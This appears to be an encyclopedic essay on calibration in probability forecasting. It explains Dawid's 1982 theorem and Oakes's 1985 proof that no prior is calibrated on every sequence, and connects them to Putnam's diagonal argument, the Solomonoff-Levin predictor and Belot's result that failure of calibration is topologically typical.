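# Oakes's 1985 proof that self-calibrating priors do not exist

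## Calibration and Dawid's theorem of 1982

A probability forecaster is calibrated if the announced probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster good, but many statisticians and meteorologists treat it as a minimum requirement. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the British statistician A. Philip Dawid proved that any forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must be certain, in advance, of being calibrated in the long run. He also wondered whether some such forecaster might be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. David Oakes gave a one-page proof that this is impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985).

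The problem came out of medicine, although Dawid's paper uses rain as its example. In Vovk and Shafer's *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he recalled twice-yearly meetings between statisticians at University College London and a group of eminent doctors, who wanted a principled way to spend limited resources on clinical tests. When the discussion turned to probabilistic predictions, Dawid began to think about how anyone could test them. A single forecast is hard to test, because rain on a day given a 30 percent chance doesn't refute it, but a long run of forecasts provides more evidence.

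### The daily rain forecast

Each day the forecaster looks at the record of past weather and announces a probability $p_i$ that it will rain on day $i$. The outcome is $y_i = 1$ if it rains and $y_i = 0$ if it stays dry. It then joins the record, and the forecaster moves on to day $i+1$. The forecast must come before the outcome, a requirement Dawid calls "no peeping" in the lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*.

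The forecaster therefore gets feedback along the way. Someone who submitted all 365 forecasts in advance would face a different problem, as would someone who answered a batch of questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, without learning the answers between questions.

A forecasting system is a rule that turns each finite record into a probability for the next day. One way to get such a rule is to start from a prior, written Π, which is a probability distribution over whole infinite sequences of wet and dry days. The forecast is then the conditional probability of rain given the record:

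$$p_i = \Pi(y_i = 1 \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

If Π gives probability 0.4 to rain on day 1 and 0.3 to rain on both of the first two days, then after a wet first day the forecast for the second is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Dawid also allows the record to include anything else the forecaster has learned, such as pressure charts, and the same argument still holds.

A forecaster whose probabilities all come from one prior in this way is coherent. The term goes back to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who read probabilities as betting prices. A forecaster who gives rain probability $p$ regards $p$ as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. No set of bets that a coherent forecaster regards as fair can be certain to lose money overall, and the laws of probability follow from this requirement. Coherence requires very little beyond those laws. In a comment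 printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of none on every even-numbered day is coherent.

### Three versions of calibration

The simplest version compares days with exactly the same forecast. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, restrict forecasts to a finite list of values and require that, for each value $x$, it rains on a proportion $x$ of the days with forecast $x$. Oakes's paper also uses this version. But if the forecaster may announce any number, someone who never repeats a number passes automatically.

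Researchers who study real forecasters usually group forecasts into bands, such as 0.60 to 0.69, and plot each band's average forecast against the proportion of its events that happened (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013, *A cautionary note on global recalibration*). A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Dawid's idealised version takes a value ω and a small margin δ, and considers all the days with a forecast within δ of ω. If there are infinitely many such days, the difference between their frequency of rain and their average forecast should tend to zero.

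A forecaster can pass both checks and still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose it rains every other day, starting with day 1, and the forecaster says 1/2 every day. The only forecast is 1/2, and the frequency of rain is 1/2. But it always rains on the odd-numbered days, so anyone who checked those days alone would see that the forecasts were too low.

The third version allows such checks. A selection rule picks the days to examine, and it may use anything known before the outcome, including that day's forecast. Dawid's slides offer the example of days that follow two rainy days and have a forecast below 0.5. Write $\xi_i = 1$ if the rule picks day $i$ and $\xi_i = 0$ if it does not, and let $\nu_k = \xi_1 + \dots + \xi_k$ be the number of days picked so far. The forecaster is calibrated for this rule if either the rule picks only finitely many days or

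$$\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \xi_i\,(y_i - p_i) \to 0,$$

which means that the frequency of rain and the average forecast on the picked days draw together. "Pick the days with forecast exactly 0.3" is itself a selection rule, and so is "pick the days with a forecast within 0.01 of 0.3", so this version covers the other two.

How much calibration demands depends on which rules for picking days are allowed. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot names two extremes. High-low calibration uses just two rules, one picking the days with a forecast of at least 1/2 and the other picking the rest. Computable calibration uses every rule that a computer program could carry out, and is so strict that it nearly determines the forecasts. In a follow-up paper, *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proved that two sequences of forecasts that both meet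 his calibration criterion on the same outcomes must agree in the limit. The reason is simple when both forecasters are computable. If one forecast exceeded the other by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days, a rule could pick those days. The average forecasts on those days would stay at least 0.1 apart, so the frequency of rain could not match both.

A well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily informative. DeGroot and Fienberg note that someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is well calibrated under the exact-value version but useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

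### The theorem and its proof

Dawid's theorem holds for any prior Π and any selection rule. With Π-probability one, if the rule picks infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days tends to zero. That is, Π itself assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which this fails.

The proof follows the forecast errors $y_i - p_i$. Given the record, $y_i$ has mean $p_i$ under Π, because that is how the forecaster arrived at $p_i$. So each error has conditional mean zero. Now add up the errors on the picked days, giving the $n$-th picked day the weight $1/n$:

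$$U_k = \sum_{i \le k,\ \xi_i = 1} \frac{y_i - p_i}{\nu_i}.$$

The choice of day and its weight depend only on the record and the forecast, which are known before the outcome, so each new term still has conditional mean zero. $U_k$ is therefore a martingale, a running total whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

The total $U_k$ has bounded variance. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. In a martingale the variances of the separate terms add. The squared weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on sum to $\pi^2/6$ (here π is the number 3.14159…). The variance of $U_k$ therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/24$, about 0.41, however long the forecasting goes on.

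Two standard results complete the proof. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability one. Kronecker's lemma is a fact about ordinary, non-random series: if $x_1/1 + x_2/2 + x_3/3 + \dots$ converges, then the plain average of $x_1, \dots, x_n$ tends to zero. The theorem follows when the $x$'s are the errors on the picked days, because their average then tends to zero. Dawid uses the same argument to show that the gap shrinks faster than $\nu_k^{-\alpha}$ for every α below 1/2.

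Π both produces the forecasts and supplies the probability that they succeed. The proof does not involve how the weather actually behaves.

Dawid's theorem requires that the rule for selecting days not use the outcome. A rule that did could select only dry days, and the frequency of rain would then be zero whatever the forecasts were. The proof would fail because the errors would no longer have conditional mean zero. With a forecast of 0.3, a rule that selects the day only if it stays dry contributes an error of −0.3 with probability 0.7 and zero otherwise, for a mean of −0.21. The rule can use the forecast, because the forecast is already fixed when the day is selected.

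The theorem also applies to one rule at a time, but it extends to any countable list of rules, such as the computable ones, because a countable union of sets of probability zero has probability zero. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he had wanted computability more for this countability than for its own sake. The theorem does not extend to all rules at once. For any sequence with infinitely many rainy days, some fixed list of dates contains exactly those days, and forecasters are calibrated on that list only if their average forecast for those days tends to 1.

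John Pratt had set out a special case of Dawid's theorem in 1962, in an unpublished seminar paper at Harvard's business school. DeGroot and Fienberg credit Pratt and Dawid together with the result that a coherent forecaster must be calibrated almost surely. Dawid cites Pratt for an argument about medians. Suppose that each day the forecaster names the temperature that tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The event "tomorrow beats the median" then has forecast 1/2 every day, whatever happened on earlier days. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives any particular run of $n$ results probability $1/2^n$, as for tosses of a fair coin. So, without any assumption about how temperatures behave, a coherent forecaster must assign a probability of less than one in a billion to the maximum beating the median on 80 or more of the next 100 days.

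### Laplace's rule

Dawid's worked example is a very old forecasting system, Laplace's rule. After $r$ rainy days in $n$, it gives the next day the probability

$$p_{n+1} = \frac{r+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule comes from a prior under which each day is an independent toss of the same biased coin, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its forecast probability of rain starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one wet day, and follows the observed frequency more closely as the record grows.

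If the frequency $r/n$ converges to a limit λ, so do the forecasts. Any narrow band away from λ then contains only finitely many forecasts. A band around λ contains every forecast from some day on, and it rains on a proportion λ of those days. So Laplace's rule passes the band check whenever the frequency of rain has a limit, which it does with probability one if the weather is a run of independent tosses.

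The band check is a poor test of the coin-tossing assumption, because the frequency also settles down under nearly any other process one would think of. Dawid's remedy is to check only the days that follow a wet day. If the tosses are independent, rain should be as common on those days as on any other. If wet days tend to follow wet days, rain will be more common on the days checked, and the forecasts for them will be too low.

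Strictly alternating weather shows the failure with easy numbers:

| Day | Forecast by Laplace's rule | Weather | Day after rain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | rain | no |
| 2 | 2/3 | dry | yes |
| 3 | 1/2 | rain | no |
| 4 | 3/5 | dry | yes |
| 5 | 1/2 | rain | no |
| 6 | 4/7 | dry | yes |

The forecasts approach 1/2 and it rains half the time, so the rule passes the band check. It also passes high-low calibration, since no forecast is below 1/2. But on the days after rain, the average forecast tends to 1/2 even though it never rains. In this example the rule also fails the exact-value check, because the forecast is exactly 1/2 on every odd-numbered day and all of those days are wet.

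This does not conflict with the theorem, which allows exceptions that have probability zero under the prior. The prior behind Laplace's rule gives the six days in the table a probability of 1/140, and that probability shrinks to zero as the alternation continues, so the sequence is one of the allowed exceptions.

### Correcting a bad record

Dawid shows that it is incoherent for a forecaster to correct new forecasts using the record of past ones. Suppose a forecaster finds that it rained on only 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.3. The correction would be to say 0.2 the next time the calculation gives 0.3. Several writers before Dawid had proposed something like this, and he agrees that it seems very sensible.

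In a one-off batch of questions, a forecaster could hold 0.3 before seeing the calibration results and 0.2 after, because the results are new information. But a daily forecaster's $p_i$ is already the probability of rain given the whole record, including every past forecast of 0.3 and its outcome. Moving to 0.2 therefore gives one event two probabilities on the same information. A forecaster who treated both as fair prices would buy a rain ticket at 0.3, sell it back at 0.2 and lose 0.1 whether or not it rained. The abstract of Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) draws a similar distinction: with feedback on every earlier outcome, a coherent assessor always expects to be calibrated, while without it, on a set of events judged exchangeable (their order makes no difference), the assessor expects this only if the events are also judged independent.

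A forecaster can still learn from mistakes without changing the prior. Laplace's rule, for example, revises the forecast daily. A forecaster who had planned the correction in advance could have used a different prior that gave a forecast of 0.2 from the start. But coherence rules out adding a correction from outside the prior.

Kadane and Fischhoff later gave a separate argument that does not depend on the daily setting. Suppose a single curve $f$ corrects every probability $p$ to $f(p)$. Split tomorrow's possible temperatures into ten ranges, each with probability 0.1. The corrected probabilities must add up to 1, so $f(0.1) = 0.1$. Three of the ranges together have probability 0.3, and adding their corrected values gives $f(0.3) = 0.3$. The same reasoning works for every fraction, so the only curve consistent with the laws of probability is $f(p) = p$, which changes nothing. A correction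 that depends on the event can satisfy those laws, for instance one that turns 80 percent for rain into 70 and 20 percent for no rain into 30.

A coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, and cannot correct the forecasts from outside the prior if the record turns out to be bad. Dawid was uneasy about this because he knew that real forecasters are often miscalibrated. The one way he saw to avoid the conflict was a self-calibrating prior, whose forecasts would be calibrated on every possible sequence, not only on a set of sequences to which the prior gives probability one. Such a prior would have to include corrections for its own past miscalibration, while staying coherent and still expressing what the forecaster was willing to bet. Because calibration can be checked with so many selection rules, Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible"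 that such a prior could exist.

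## Oakes's proof and the adversarial sequence

A prior is not self-calibrating if its forecasts are miscalibrated on even one sequence of outcomes. Oakes described a random process in which the weather depends on the forecasts, and argued that under this process the forecasts are miscalibrated with probability one. At least one bad sequence must then exist, because otherwise the probability would be zero, though Oakes didn't write one down.

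### Oakes's random Nature

Oakes supposes that Nature, meaning whatever process produces the weather, reacts to each forecast. When the forecast is $p_i$, it rains with probability $f(p_i)$, where

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{for } 0 \le x \le \tfrac12, \\ 1 - x & \text{for } \tfrac12 < x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

After a forecast of 0.3 it rains with probability 0.8, and after a forecast of 0.7 with probability 0.3. There is no $x$ for which $f(x) = x$. If $x$ is at most 1/2, $f(x)$ is larger than $x$ by exactly 1/2. If $x$ is above 1/2, $f(x)$ is below 1/2 and so smaller than $x$. (The function has to jump somewhere to manage this, and it jumps at 1/2.)

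Suppose the forecast is exactly $a$ on infinitely many days. On each of those days it rains with probability $f(a)$ regardless of the earlier weather, so the outcomes behave like tosses of a coin with bias $f(a)$, and the frequency of rain tends to $f(a)$. For example, if the forecast is 0.3 infinitely often, it rains on about 80 percent of those days in the long run.

Dawid's theorem makes this step rigorous. Nature's strategy produces a distribution P over sequences, which is itself a prior with forecasts $f(p_i)$. Selecting the days on which $p_i = a$ is a legitimate selection rule, so the theorem applied to P implies that the frequency of rain on those days tends to $f(a)$ with P-probability one.

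Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, uses the same function to argue that Dawid's theorem is false. Kim assumes that the forecaster gives positive probability to Nature behaving as Oakes describes. A coherent forecaster cannot do this because, by Dawid's theorem, if the forecast $a$ recurs infinitely often, Π gives probability zero to a limiting frequency other than $a$. Oakes's conclusion holds with probability one under P, which is a different distribution from Π.

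### Forecasts that never repeat

Oakes's proof needs a forecast value that recurs infinitely often. If the forecaster rounds to whole percentages, there are only 101 possible values, so at least one must recur infinitely often. But the definition of a prior doesn't require rounding. Dawid had proved a much stronger form of calibration, which matters for priors that never repeat a forecast, but Oakes sets it aside as something that "need not concern us here".

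Consider a forecaster who treats the days as independent and gives day $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac12 + \frac{1}{i+2}.$$

The forecasts are 5/6, 3/4, 7/10 and so on, falling towards 1/2 without repeating. This prior therefore passes Oakes's exact-value check on every possible sequence, which makes it self-calibrating in an empty sense.

One might hope that a wider check, such as a band, would expose this forecaster under Oakes's Nature. It would not. All the forecasts are above 1/2, so Nature's probability of rain on day $i$ is $1 - p_i = 1/2 - 1/(i+2)$, which also tends to 1/2. On day 98 the forecast is 0.51 and Nature's probability is 0.49. The forecast error splits into two parts:

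$$y_i - p_i = \bigl(y_i - f(p_i)\bigr) - \frac{2}{i+2}.$$

For any selection rule that picks infinitely many days, Dawid's theorem for P implies that the average of the first part over those days tends to zero with P-probability one. The average of the second part tends to zero because its terms do. So for each such rule, this forecaster is calibrated with P-probability one, and Oakes's construction produces no counterexample.

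Oakes's Nature can fail to make forecasts miscalibrated only when they accumulate at 1/2 from above, where the distance between $x$ and $1 - x$ shrinks to zero. If the forecasts stay out of some narrow strip just above 1/2, Nature makes them miscalibrated, whether or not any value repeats. Having Nature react more strongly to the forecast removes the exception.

### The adversarial sequence

Let the probability of rain be 1 when the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Chance then plays no part, and Nature's strategy yields a single sequence:

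$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i < \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } p_i \ge \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

This definition is not circular. The forecast $p_1$ depends on no outcomes and determines $y_1$. The forecast $p_2$ depends only on $y_1$ and determines $y_2$, and so on.

On days with a forecast below 1/2, the error $y_i - p_i$ is $1 - p_i$, which is more than 1/2. On the remaining days the error is $-p_i$, which is −1/2 or less. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and the average error over that group cannot tend to zero because it always stays at least 1/2 away from zero. High-low calibration therefore fails. Its two selection rules are about as simple as such rules can be, so most stricter kinds of calibration fail too.

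This proof needs no law of large numbers, and it works whether or not any forecast repeats. For the forecaster whose probabilities fall from 5/6 towards 1/2, the adversarial sequence has no rain on any day, although the average forecast tends to 1/2. The failure also affects a large share of the days, because after any number of days at least one of the two groups contains at least half of them, and the average error in that group is at least 1/2 in absolute value.

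Laplace's rule gives a less trivial sequence:

| Day | Forecast by Laplace's rule | Weather | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | dry | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | rain | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | dry | −1/2 |
| 4 | 2/5 | rain | 3/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | dry | −1/2 |
| 6 | 3/7 | rain | 4/7 |

Wet and dry days alternate forever. Laplace's rule passed high-low calibration when the sequence began with a wet day, because none of its forecasts fell below 1/2. When the sequence begins with a dry day, the rule fails, because every second forecast is below 1/2 and it rains on all of those days.

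Whether a band check finds the fault depends on where the band lies. A single band from 0.3 to 0.6 contains all the forecasts in the table and the later ones. Their average tends to 1/2 and it rains half the time, so the check finds no fault. But a band from 0.5 to 0.6 contains only the forecasts of exactly 1/2, and it rains on none of those days, so the check finds the fault.

Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, analyses a similar case, with forecasts of 1/2 on odd days and $1/2 - 1/n$ on even days $n$. These forecasts converge to 1/2. The error appears in a band with 1/2 at its edge, whereas a band centred on 1/2 shows none in the limit. If the rules allowed only bands centred on values that the forecasts repeatedly approach, this argument for the impossibility would fail. Perchet could not establish whether any deterministic system would then pass on every sequence.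 High-low calibration avoids the question by checking the two sides of 1/2 separately.

The failure can also be measured in money. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) add a bettor who trades tickets that pay 1 if it rains, priced at the forecast probability $p$. A bettor with capital $K$ buys $K/(1-p)$ tickets when $p$ is below 1/2, and sells $K/p$ tickets otherwise. On the adversarial sequence, the capital doubles every day. Against Laplace's rule, a bettor who starts with 1 sells two tickets at 1/2 on the first day, and has 2 when it stays dry. On the second day, the bettor buys three tickets at 1/3, and has 4 when it rains. After twenty days, the capital exceeds a million. The bettor never risks going into debt, because the capital always covers the largest possible loss.

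This does not make the forecaster incoherent, because the bets were not certain to lose. They lose only because the weather goes against the forecast every time.

### Forecasters of every kind

Oakes wrote about priors, but the construction of the adversarial sequence uses only the forecasts. It works against any deterministic forecasting system, including one put together without any thought of Bayesian coherence. In fact the two classes are almost the same, because every deterministic system defines a prior. Multiply the probabilities that the system gives to the successive outcomes:

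$$\Pi(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,y_i}(1-p_i)^{1-y_i}.$$

Under Laplace's rule, the record dry, rain, dry has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probabilities of a record's two possible continuations always add up to the probability of the record itself, so by a standard theorem these probabilities extend to a distribution over infinite sequences. The conditional probabilities of that distribution are the system's original forecasts, except after records to which the system gave probability zero, such as rain after a forecast of 0. After such a record the conditional probability is undefined, so the system's rule has to supply the next forecast.

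Dawid hoped for a prior that corrected its own past miscalibration. A forecaster can write a rule that adjusts for the calibration record, and the adjusted forecasts will be those of some prior. But the rule still produces a definite number each morning, and the adversarial sequence responds to that number, so Oakes's proof still applies. Giving up coherence to gain calibration does not help either. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a machine-learning paper, states Oakes's result generally, as a limit on every deterministic algorithm.

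### The impossibility of inductive inference

The journal printed separate comments by Dawid and the statistician Mark Schervish directly after Oakes's page. *Publications*, Dawid's list of his own papers, gives the title of his comment as *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*. Later authors differ somewhat on who contributed what. V'yugin's *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) attributes the adversarial sequence to Oakes and describes Dawid's comment as containing "a different proof". Belot and Perchet credit both Oakes and Dawid with the result. Since Oakes's page has only the random Nature, the deterministic sequence probably entered this debate through Dawid. Vovk and Shafer trace the idea back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, citing Dawid's comment.

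The title makes sense once a computer program calculates the forecasts. Suppose the forecasts are always fractions, so that the program can tell whether each one is below 1/2. A slightly longer program can then generate the adversarial sequence. It runs the forecasting program on the record so far, then records that the next event occurs if the forecast is below 1/2 and that it doesn't otherwise.

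The longer program can also serve as a forecaster. If it forecasts 1 before each wet day and 0 before each dry one, it makes no errors on this sequence. On the sequence built against Laplace's rule, it only has to predict a dry first day and then the opposite of the previous day's weather. So one algorithm can fail completely on a sequence that another predicts easily. The longer program has its own adversarial sequence, which some other program predicts perfectly. Combining the programs doesn't end the regress, because the combination is also a program and has its own adversarial sequence.

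The restriction to fractions avoids the problem that a program that can calculate a number to any desired precision may still never establish whether it equals 1/2 or lies just below it. Without this restriction, one can calculate each forecast to within 0.1 and let it rain if the estimate is below 1/2. The true forecast is then below 0.6 on wet days and at least 0.4 on dry days, so every error is still at least 0.4. Anyone who checks the days with low estimates separately from the rest will find the miscalibration.

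### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, a programme to define how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction. He read it as an attempt to design the best possible learning machine. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2017), reconstructs the argument as a conflict between two requirements on a probability function for sequences of zeros and ones:

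- If the data follow a pattern that a program could generate, the probability of the next item in the pattern must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there.
- The function must be computable, at least to the extent that a program can find a point at which the probability has risen above 1/2.

Putnam's construction begins with a run of 0s. Since an endless run of 0s is computable, the probability of another 0 must at some point exceed 1/2. A program finds such a point and puts a 1 there. It then adds more 0s until the probability of a 0 again exceeds 1/2, puts in another 1, and repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the function infinitely often gives the item that comes next a probability below 1/2, so the function violates the first requirement.

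Putnam's recipe produces the adversarial sequence if the program can compare probabilities with 1/2 exactly and breaks each run at the first opportunity. Each item is then 0 when the forecast probability of a 1 is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Against Laplace's rule, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, as in the table. Putnam was asking whether a method could learn every computable pattern, but the same sequence also settles whether it is calibrated.

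Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also expresses the failure as a prediction loss. If the loss on each item is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to it, the method loses at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

Carnap objected that some of Putnam's patterns were not worth learning. One of them put red objects at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. He was willing to consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. A computable method can learn all laws of that kind, so the restriction answers Putnam's first requirement. Laplace's rule would still fail, because its adversarial sequence follows a law of this kind. The restriction also does not prevent miscalibration, since every computable method still has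 an adversarial sequence.

Putnam believed that ordinary scientific method escaped his argument. A scientist who always accepts the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data will eventually settle on the true one, provided somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that this moves the difficulty to the supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so a supply that includes them all is incomputable. A Bayesian with the same supply could spread a prior over it and learn just as well.

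### The Solomonoff-Levin predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a forecasting system that learns every computable pattern, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. The system uses a universal computer, one that can run any program, with a stream of coin tosses as its input. If $Q(x)$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string $x$, then the forecast probability of a 1 after $x$ is $Q(x1)/Q(x)$.

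Suppose that a program of 100 bits generates the weather. The coin tosses produce that program with probability $2^{-100}$, so $Q$ gives every initial stretch of the true sequence at least that probability. The probability of a stretch is the product of the probabilities that $Q$ gave to each successive outcome. If those probabilities were 1/2 or less on more than 100 days, the product would be below $2^{-100}$. So the predictor favours the wrong outcome on at most 100 days, and its probabilities for the true outcomes tend to 1. The same argument works for a program of any length, so the predictor is calibrated on every sequence that a program can generate.

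Therefore, no program can generate this predictor's adversarial sequence. That sequence still exists, so Oakes's conclusion applies to the Solomonoff-Levin predictor as to any other. Dismissing this conclusion would require assuming that Nature produces only computable sequences. Sterkenburg quotes Schervish, who doubted that Nature was "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

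The predictor meets Putnam's first requirement by violating the second. A program can approximate $Q(x)$ from below by trying more and more inputs and adding up the probabilities of those that produce $x$. The total never falls, but the program can never determine how much further it will rise, because an input that has produced nothing so far may still produce $x$. One might count approximation from below as a weaker kind of computability and argue that the predictor is the best method that is computable in this sense.

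Sterkenburg finds that this defence fails because a forecaster needs the ratio $Q(x1)/Q(x)$, not just $Q$. The estimates of both the numerator and the denominator rise as the calculation proceeds, so the ratio may go up or down. Putnam's construction shows that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. Such a program could find the points at which the probability of another zero exceeds 1/2 and use them to build a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. This is impossible, because the predictor learns all computable sequences.

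The remaining standard is computability in the limit. A program can issue a series of guesses at each forecast that eventually settle on the right value, though there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Anyone who accepts a forecaster of this kind as a method must accept all the others as competitors. For each of them, including the Solomonoff-Levin predictor, there is a sequence, also computable in the limit, that it never learns but some competitor does. Weakening the standard further only produces a larger class with the same problem, so Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's argument still holds.

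## Why both theorems hold, and what they say about Bayesian confidence

Both theorems can be true because a set of sequences can have probability zero without being empty. Dawid proved that, for any prior Π and any selection rule, the set of sequences on which Π is miscalibrated has Π-probability zero. Oakes proved that such sequences exist for every prior.

The adversarial sequence fits both results. Each day's outcome is one to which the forecast gave a probability of at most 1/2, and multiplying over the first $n$ days gives

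$$\Pi(y_1, \dots, y_n) \le 2^{-n}.$$

For ten days the bound is 1/1024. Under Laplace's rule, the five dry days each have probability 1/2, and the five wet days have probabilities 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and 5/11. Multiplying these gives 1/2772, which is below the bound. The product tends to zero as the number of days grows, so the infinite sequence has probability zero.

A sequence can be bad for a forecaster without being less probable than other sequences. Someone who treats the weather as tosses of a fair coin forecasts a 1/2 chance of rain every day and gives every ten-day record a probability of 1/1024. The adversarial sequence against this forecaster is dry forever, and it is as probable as any other sequence. But it belongs to the set of sequences in which the frequency of rain does not tend to 1/2, and that whole set has probability zero. The remaining sequences together have probability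 one, although each has probability zero.

### Widening the prior

One could reply that the prior was too narrow, and Dawid's paper gives this some support. If the prior covers a family of distributions that includes the true one, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and are calibrated. So a forecaster worried about a particular hostile Nature could give it some probability from the start.

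Let P be a Nature that defeats Π, and mix the two half and half:

$$M = \tfrac12 \Pi + \tfrac12 P.$$

The mixture M is itself a prior, so by Dawid's theorem it gives probability zero to the sequences on which its own forecasts are miscalibrated. The M-probability of any set is at least half its P-probability, so P also gives those sequences probability zero, and M is calibrated against P.

For example, Π could be Laplace's rule, and P could assign probability 1 to dry and wet days alternating, starting with a dry one. If the weather does alternate this way, the mixture's forecasts of rain for the first three days are 1/4, 7/9 and 1/14, and they soon alternate between values near 0 and near 1. After ten days, the mixture assigns probability 2772/2773 to the alternation lasting forever.

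But the mixture has its own adversary. The first forecast is 1/4, so the adversary makes it rain. That rules out the alternating sequence, so from then on the mixture gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule. The adversary continues with dry, dry, rain, dry, rain, dry, rain and so on. This is the old adversarial sequence with its first two days swapped, and the mixture is as badly calibrated on it as Laplace's rule was on the original.

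A forecaster can put weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on over an infinite list of Natures and be calibrated against each, but the resulting mixture is itself a prior, so there is still a Nature that defeats it. A prior can give positive probability to a Nature that defeats some other prior, because that Nature reacts to the other prior's forecasts, but it cannot give positive probability to a Nature that is certain to defeat its own forecasts.

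### How many sequences go wrong

In his 1985 comment on Oakes's paper, Schervish showed that every forecasting system fails high-low calibration on uncountably many sequences, not just one. Suppose the adversary chooses the weather on every day except days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which are left free. The free days make up a vanishing share of the record, so the forecasts stay miscalibrated however those days are filled. Each way of filling them gives a different bad sequence, and there are as many ways as there are infinite sequences of zeros and ones, which is more than any list could contain.

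Schervish also showed that uncountably many sequences each defeat every computable forecasting system. He concluded, as quoted by Belot, that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

Dawid answered in a note to *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*. The forecasts of any computable prior form a computable system, and the prior gives probability zero to the sequences that defeat that system. Schervish's second set contains only sequences that defeat every computable system, so every computable prior gives the set probability zero. Dawid thought that the set must be sparse in some intuitive sense.

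This answers Schervish's point about the number of sequences, since an uncountable set can still be tiny. The standard example is the Cantor set, which is what remains after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has uncountably many points but a total length of zero. But Dawid's reply relies on the probabilities of the same forecasters whose reliability is in question. An incomputable prior could put all its probability on one of Schervish's sequences.

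### Belot's theorem

Belot measured the set of failures without using a prior. In topology, a set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that rules out every sequence in the set. An example is the set of sequences in which days 1 and 2 have the same weather, days 3 and 4 have the same weather, and so on. Any finite record can be extended to include a mismatched pair, which rules out every sequence in this set. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible and call a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

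Belot's theorem is that every forecasting system passes high-low calibration on only a meagre set of sequences, and in this sense failure is typical.

Belot's proof uses the Banach–Mazur game, in which two players build an infinite sequence. Player 1 writes a finite string of outcomes, Player 2 adds another, and they continue in turn forever. Player 1 wins if the resulting sequence lies in some set A agreed in advance. John Oxtoby proved in 1957 that A is meagre exactly when Player 2 has a strategy that always wins.

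1. Let A be the set of sequences on which the forecasting system passes high-low calibration. Player 2 has to keep the finished sequence out of A.
2. On each turn, Player 2 chooses outcomes by the rule that produces the adversarial sequence.
3. Player 2 goes on until the average error is at least 1/4 away from zero, either on all the days so far with forecasts below 1/2 or on all the others. This always happens eventually. If $N$ days came before the turn, then $10N$ more are enough. At least $5N$ of them fall in the same group, with errors of at least 1/2 in the same direction, and the earlier days can cancel at most $N$ of that total. The average is then at least $(2.5N - N)/6N = 1/4$.
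4. Player 1 may repair the damage on the next turn, but Player 2 can always repeat it.
5. Player 2 has infinitely many turns, so at least one of the two groups shows an average error of 1/4 or more infinitely often. That average cannot tend to zero, and the sequence is not in A.

Suppose Player 1 opens with 100 wet days against Laplace's rule, which then forecasts rain with probability 101/102. Player 2 adds 101 dry days. The forecasts for all 201 days are at least 1/2, and their average error is about −0.33, so Player 2 can stop.

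The result extends to all computable systems together, because there are only countably many programs and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre. The sequences on which at least one computable system is calibrated therefore form a meagre set, and the set that Dawid called sparse contains nearly all sequences in the topological sense.

### Why probability and topology disagree

Even for a fair coin, a set can be large in probability but small topologically. The sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 have probability one, by the law of large numbers, but they form a meagre set.

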